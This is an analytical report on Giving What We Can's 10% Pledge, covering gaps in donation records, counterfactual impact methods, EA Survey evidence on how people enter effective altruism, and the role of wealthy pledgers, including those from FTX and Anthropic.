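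The records can also overstate giving, because some pledgers enter a recurring donation and the entry continues after they stop giving. A preliminary analysis suggested that correcting this could lower recorded lifetime donations by 20% or more, though a larger allowance for unrecorded gifts would partly offset the reduction. Giving What We Can now asks people to confirm their recurring donations every year.

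In February 2026, Giving What We Can wrote that it had data on donations from only about 30% of its pledgers. It had weak evidence that many of the others were not keeping their pledge, and weaker, anecdotal evidence that many were. It has made pledge fulfilment a priority, and plans to make donations easier to record and to contact pledgers who don't record them.

Critics on the forum have argued that, given these figures, the organisation misleads people by publicising how many have signed. The evaluation's author replied that the website states only how many people have taken a pledge, that many committed pledgers never record their donations, and that readers have no reason to assume 90% of signatories are donating.

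The reply is accurate about the wording, but Giving What We Can's mission makes the number matter more than it would for an ordinary fundraiser. The organisation publicises its pledgers so that others will see giving 10% as something people do. At the start of 2026, about 10,000 people had signed up, and it could see donations from roughly 3,000. If most of the rest have stopped giving, the public count makes giving 10% look more common than it is, and people who discover that may trust the next figure less.

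### How far the method decides the answer

Giving What We Can is one of many organisations that ask donors what they would otherwise have given. The economist Samara Mendez re-analysed data from 22 of them, in more than ten countries, for Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* (2026). Mendez put every estimate on the same basis to separate real differences between donors from differences in the organisations' survey questions and calculations. Among organisations with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the difference in their estimates came from differences in method. Mendez also disputes a widespread belief that effective altruists would have made their donations anyway.

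A funder therefore can't conclude much from one organisation claiming to cause 33% of its donations and another 60%. Estimates also vary with the method used within a single organisation. Using Giving What We Can's previous method, Whitfield estimated from a survey of 2023 donations that pledgers gave 31% more than they had recorded. A new analysis of the same survey, which adjusted for non-respondents and the size of donations, lowered the estimate to 15%.

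A shared method would make comparisons fairer, and Giving What We Can has offered other organisations a framework in Whitfield (2025), *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1*. But having every organisation ask the same question would not remove any bias in how donors answer it.

### What the multiplier leaves out

The evaluation for 2023–2024 omits giving by companies that pledge a share of their profits or revenue, gifts that pledgers make after retirement, and donations by people who have resigned their pledge. It also omits giving by people who never pledge or use the platform, which matters more for the mission.

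Suppose a pledger tells two colleagues about her giving, and both pick up the habit from her. One takes the 10% Pledge and records his donations. The other sets up a monthly gift on a charity's own website, without Giving What We Can knowing. The multiplier includes only the first colleague's donations, but the money the organisation spent on encouraging the pledger to talk about her giving still counts as a cost. CEARCH tried to allow for some effects on people who don't pledge, but Tan said there wasn't the data to measure many such effects.

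When a pledger's colleague also pledges, that is little evidence of a norm, because she may have persuaded him with arguments. His donations add the same amount to the multiplier whether a norm or her arguments led him to pledge.

A successful norm could even lower the multiplier. Whitfield's team asks pledgers what they would have given if they had never encountered Giving What We Can. In an office where most people already gave 10% of their income, a new pledger who had learned the habit from colleagues might truthfully answer "about the same". Whitfield's team would then credit the organisation with none of that person's giving, even if its earlier work had made giving 10% normal there.

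## Bringing people into effective altruism and influencing wealthy donors

The multiplier also leaves out everything pledgers do besides giving. Suppose an accountant takes the 10% Pledge at 24, starts reading about how charities compare, and at 30 leaves her firm to work on preventing pandemics for half the pay. Giving What We Can's evaluators would see her donations shrink but would not see her new career.

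In its 2022 strategy, Giving What We Can described effects like this as a large part of its case for support. It presented giving as an easy first step into effective altruism because the basic message is simple and almost anyone can act on it. It then hoped to refer people to 80,000 Hours for careers advice, or to encourage other changes such as eating less meat. Giving also keeps people involved whatever job they do, which matters in a movement whose members often complain that it is elitist.

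Giving What We Can also expected donors to improve the movement. Donors have to decide which cause to support and when to trust an evaluator, and the organisation thought people reason more carefully when their own money is at stake. It called large donations "a hard-to-fake signal that we care". In early 2022 a few billionaires supplied much of the movement's money, and the organisation worried about how this looked to outsiders. Thousands of ordinary people giving away a tenth of their income would be evidence that the movement was sincere.

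However, the signal comes from donating, and signing a pledge costs nothing. Most pledgers record no donations, so an outsider usually can't tell whether someone with an orange diamond has donated anything.

Giving What We Can wrote that, for people who give most weight to the long-term future, these indirect effects probably outweigh the donations. It thought the donations probably mattered more for those who care more about people alive today. It put no numbers on either judgement. Elsewhere in the same document, it made the weaker claim that the indirect effects are "proportionally bigger" from the long-term point of view, which could be true even if the donations did most of the good.

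Some invented numbers show how the stronger claim could be right. Giving What We Can credits itself with about $15,000 in effective donations per 10% Pledge. If one pledger in a hundred moved into work as valuable as $2 million in donations, and would not have done so otherwise, that would add $20,000 per pledge. At one in a thousand, it would add only $2,000. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The effect could also be negative for some people, since a person who already gives 10% may feel she has done her part. Giving What We Can listed among its concerns that it might steer members away from working directly on important problems.

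Giving What We Can has not measured these effects. *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation executive summary* describes growing and improving the movement as an important part of how the organisation expects to do good, but doesn't include it in the impact estimate. The organisation's toolkit for similar groups doesn't explain how to measure influence on cultural norms either.

### How many people come in through the pledge

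The best available evidence on whether Giving What We Can brings people into effective altruism is the EA Survey, which has asked people in the movement since 2014 where they first heard of it and what helped them get involved.

Hurford, Reese and colleagues found in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that 82 of 813 respondents, about 10%, had first heard of effective altruism through Giving What We Can. Only the online forum LessWrong, with 255, and friends, with 119, introduced more people. Giving What We Can was also one of the things that 180 respondents, or 22%, said had got them more involved. In later surveys, 21% of respondents in 2020, and 22.7% of men and 18.3% of women in 2024, called it important for getting involved.

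The wording of the question has varied, but the share of members who credit the organisation seems to have stayed at around a fifth for ten years. However, *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) lists it among the sources that had become less common as a first contact, and the 2024 results showed the same decline. People who joined recently were also less likely than long-standing members to say it had helped them get involved, so the share may have held steady partly because long-standing members still answer the survey. Over the same decade, the share who credited 80,000 Hours rose from about 20% to 59.2%.

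Helping to bring in a fifth of a movement is still a respectable contribution. But respondents could choose as many influences as they liked, and in 2024 they chose between three and four on average, so many of those who named Giving What We Can would probably have got involved without it.

The sample is also far from random, because there is no list of effective altruists to draw one from. In 2014 the organisers could share the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or GiveWell, and Hurford and colleagues warned that this might have inflated LessWrong's numbers relative to the others. In 2024, 80,000 Hours referred 18.5% of respondents to the survey. Without them, the share who credited 80,000 Hours falls to 53.2%, which is still more than twice the figure for Giving What We Can. In every year, people deeply involved in the movement are more likely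 to take part. Someone who took the pledge and gives every month, but doesn't otherwise follow effective altruism, will probably never hear of the survey.

A larger problem is that the survey covers people who are already in the movement and how they got there. This gives some idea of how many effective altruists came through Giving What We Can, but to value a new pledge, someone needs to know how many pledgers go on to become effective altruists. The survey results could be the same even if 95% of pledgers never did anything beyond giving. Giving What We Can could learn more by following a group of new pledgers for several years and asking what else they had changed.

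Earlier survey analyses found that about 60% of the members who prioritise the long-term future had previously put another cause first. This fits the idea of giving as a first step, but the analyses don't show that these members started by giving.

### Why fewer people first hear of the movement this way

In the comments on the 2022 results, readers argued about the decline. A member of the survey team checked the raw numbers and found that about as many respondents as before had come through GiveWell. The number from Giving What We Can was below its earlier peak, so faster growth in other ways into the movement can't fully explain the decline.

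A commenter from Giving What We Can suggested that people now credit some of its influence to other sources. Around 2017 its local chapters became effective altruism groups, so students who would once have met the movement through a chapter now credit the group. The podcaster Sam Harris took the Company Pledge, the organisation's pledge for businesses, in connection with an episode that brought many people into the movement in 2020. Giving What We Can had done a lot of work behind the scenes, but listeners credited the podcast. This matters because Harris's show accounted for 62.6% of the podcasts that the survey team could identify in the 2022 answers.

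Another commenter pointed to differences in funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had spent at least $211 million on building up the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future. 80,000 Hours spent $2.6 million on marketing alone in 2022, while Giving What We Can's entire annual budget averaged about $760,000 in those years. The commenter also expected the survey to reach too many people concerned with the long-term future and too few GiveWell donors because of where it is advertised.

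The explanation most relevant to the mission is that donors may not feel at home in the wider movement. Giving What We Can staff sometimes heard from people who were mainly interested in giving and felt that the movement wasn't the right place for them. This is anecdotal, but the survey team had seen a related pattern after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest funders. Members focused on present-day problems were less satisfied with the movement than those focused on the long term.

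If donors are staying away from effective altruism, the pledge is a weaker route into it than Giving What We Can hoped. The organization could still succeed at its main goal, because if giving 10% became the norm among everyone who can afford it, almost all of those donors would never join a movement.

### How far the movement supplies the pledgers

The effective altruism movement also brings people to Giving What We Can. Booths at effective altruism conferences and partnerships with like-minded organisations brought in about 30% of new pledges in 2025, according to Giving What We Can. Some of those people came from outside the movement. Giving What We Can's *Turn your income into outcomes* describes a partnership in which the School for Moral Ambition, led by the historian Rutger Bregman, invites its own community to take the 10% Pledge. But most people who pay to attend an effective altruism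 conference have already accepted the case for effective giving.

Whitfield attributes the weak growth in pledges in 2023 and 2024 partly to slower growth in effective altruism, and partly to Giving What We Can not making pledges its focus until early 2024. In this explanation, the movement's slowdown held back pledges, whereas one might expect the reverse if the pledge were mainly a way into the movement. A shared cause is also possible, since the FTX scandal came just before the slowdown and could have discouraged both pledgers and new members.

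The movement may also bring in fewer donors. In 2025 its biggest recruiter, 80,000 Hours, decided to focus on careers that help the world handle advanced AI. People who join the movement looking for those jobs may be less interested in giving away part of their salary.

The effective altruism movement is much too small to supply a million pledgers. The 2022 survey reached just over 3,500 people. Even if the movement were ten times that size and every member pledged, Giving What We Can would still be about 965,000 short.

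Hurford and colleagues found that even within the effective altruism movement, most respondents gave less than 10% of their income in 2013, although they already agreed with the argument for effective giving. Of the 362 respondents whose giving could be compared with their income, 84 had given at least 10%, and the median was 3.2%. The share giving 10% may have risen since then.

Starting with effective altruists still makes some sense, because an effective altruism conference is one of the few places where a newcomer can meet dozens of pledgers in a weekend. But a dentist who sees an orange diamond on an effective altruist's profile may conclude that effective altruists give 10%, much as she knows that Mormons tithe, without feeling that anyone expects it of dentists. That conclusion becomes more natural as more pledgers come from the movement.

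For this reason, where new pledgers come from matters as well as how many there are. Giving What We Can has begun trying booths at events other than effective altruism conferences and looking for well-known advocates. A hundred pledges from a dentists' conference would do more to separate the habit of giving from membership of the movement than a hundred from an effective altruism conference.

### Whether a few rich donors matter more

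An earlier evaluation found that less than 1% of Giving What We Can's donors gave about half of the donations it recorded, which might make even a successful giving norm seem unimportant. The 2025 evaluation found that donations were less concentrated, and Giving What We Can reports that donors in the $10,000 to $100,000 range now give more in total than those in any other range.

The imbalance is enormous outside the organisation. Coefficient Giving works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. On 30 November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the two would bring their support for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. This money from one couple averages $1.5 billion a year, about 30 times what people with a 10% Pledge gave to high-impact charities in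 2025 and half of what Giving What We Can hopes a million pledgers will give each year.

These commitments also slightly weaken the case for small donors. Reid acknowledges that as more money reaches GiveWell's grants, each additional dollar does less good. But Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding far more highly cost-effective programmes than it can fund, so pledgers' money would still be useful.

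Giving What We Can accepted much of the objection in 2022. It thought a tiny number of extraordinarily wealthy people might well provide the vast majority of the money, and that the best way to raise funds was probably to approach them directly. It left that work to organisations such as Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy. Its 2026 strategy rules out advising rich donors beyond a call or two and a referral.

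Giving What We Can replied that it expected a widespread norm to influence the very wealthy too, because they would feel more pressure to give effectively once the idea was familiar. For example, a journalist might ask a billionaire why he gives away 1% of his income when his children's teacher gives 10%. Giving What We Can admitted that the size of this effect was "extremely unclear".

But if people care most about what their own group expects, a billionaire may compare himself with other billionaires and ignore what the teacher gives. No one can yet test whether a norm of giving would put pressure on wealthy donors, because the norm doesn't exist.

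### What is known about very rich pledgers

Most of the rich pledgers we know of, however, signed before they had much money. The example in the 2022 strategy was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and then the wealthiest person who identified with effective altruism. He was the 1,906th person to take the pledge. Giving What We Can had more than twice that many members by the end of 2019, the year he started FTX, so he almost certainly signed before FTX made him a billionaire. The organisation suggested that promoting its values among people like him could be hugely valuable.

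Eight months later FTX collapsed, and in November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy over the theft of billions of dollars from its customers. The case is a serious problem for the idea that giving shows sincerity. A billionaire can give away a tenth without having to live on less, as a schoolteacher would, and some of what Bankman-Fried gave away wasn't his. The case also shows the danger of relying on famous donors to set an example, since their disgrace can damage the reputations of people who praised them. This strengthens the argument for having thousands of modest donors. Giving What We Can had written before the collapse that such donors might partly protect the movement if goodwill towards it came under strain.

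A more recent group of pledgers has also become rich. Madata.GR's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* (2026), a Greek news report that relays coverage in the Wall Street Journal and the Economist, reports that at least 50 current and former employees, investors and executives of the AI company Anthropic have taken the 10% Pledge. They include its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was an unknown graduate student when he became the 43rd person on the list of pledgers in 2010. The Economist estimated the 10% commitments of three of the company's founders at about $6 billion, twice Giving What We Can's long-term annual donation target.

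It is unclear how much of that money the pledge will have caused. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, reports that all seven Anthropic founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, though they can revoke the promise. People prepared to give away 80% might well have given 10% without signing the pledge. But having pledged at 27 may also be part of the reason someone considers giving 80% at 43.

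Surveys of large donors don't clearly show whether Giving What We Can affects how much they give. The two pledgers giving more than $1 million a year who answered the 2023–2024 survey said it had not influenced their giving, and Whitfield assumed the same of several others at that level who didn't reply. A year later, Giving What We Can reported that several pledgers who now give $1 million or more said it did affect the amount. The groups are very small, and donors may not know what they would have done otherwise.

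Giving What We Can may find it easier to influence where wealthy people give than how much they give. Of the five large donors without a pledge who answered Whitfield's survey, three said it had affected which effective charities they chose, though only one had given more as a result.
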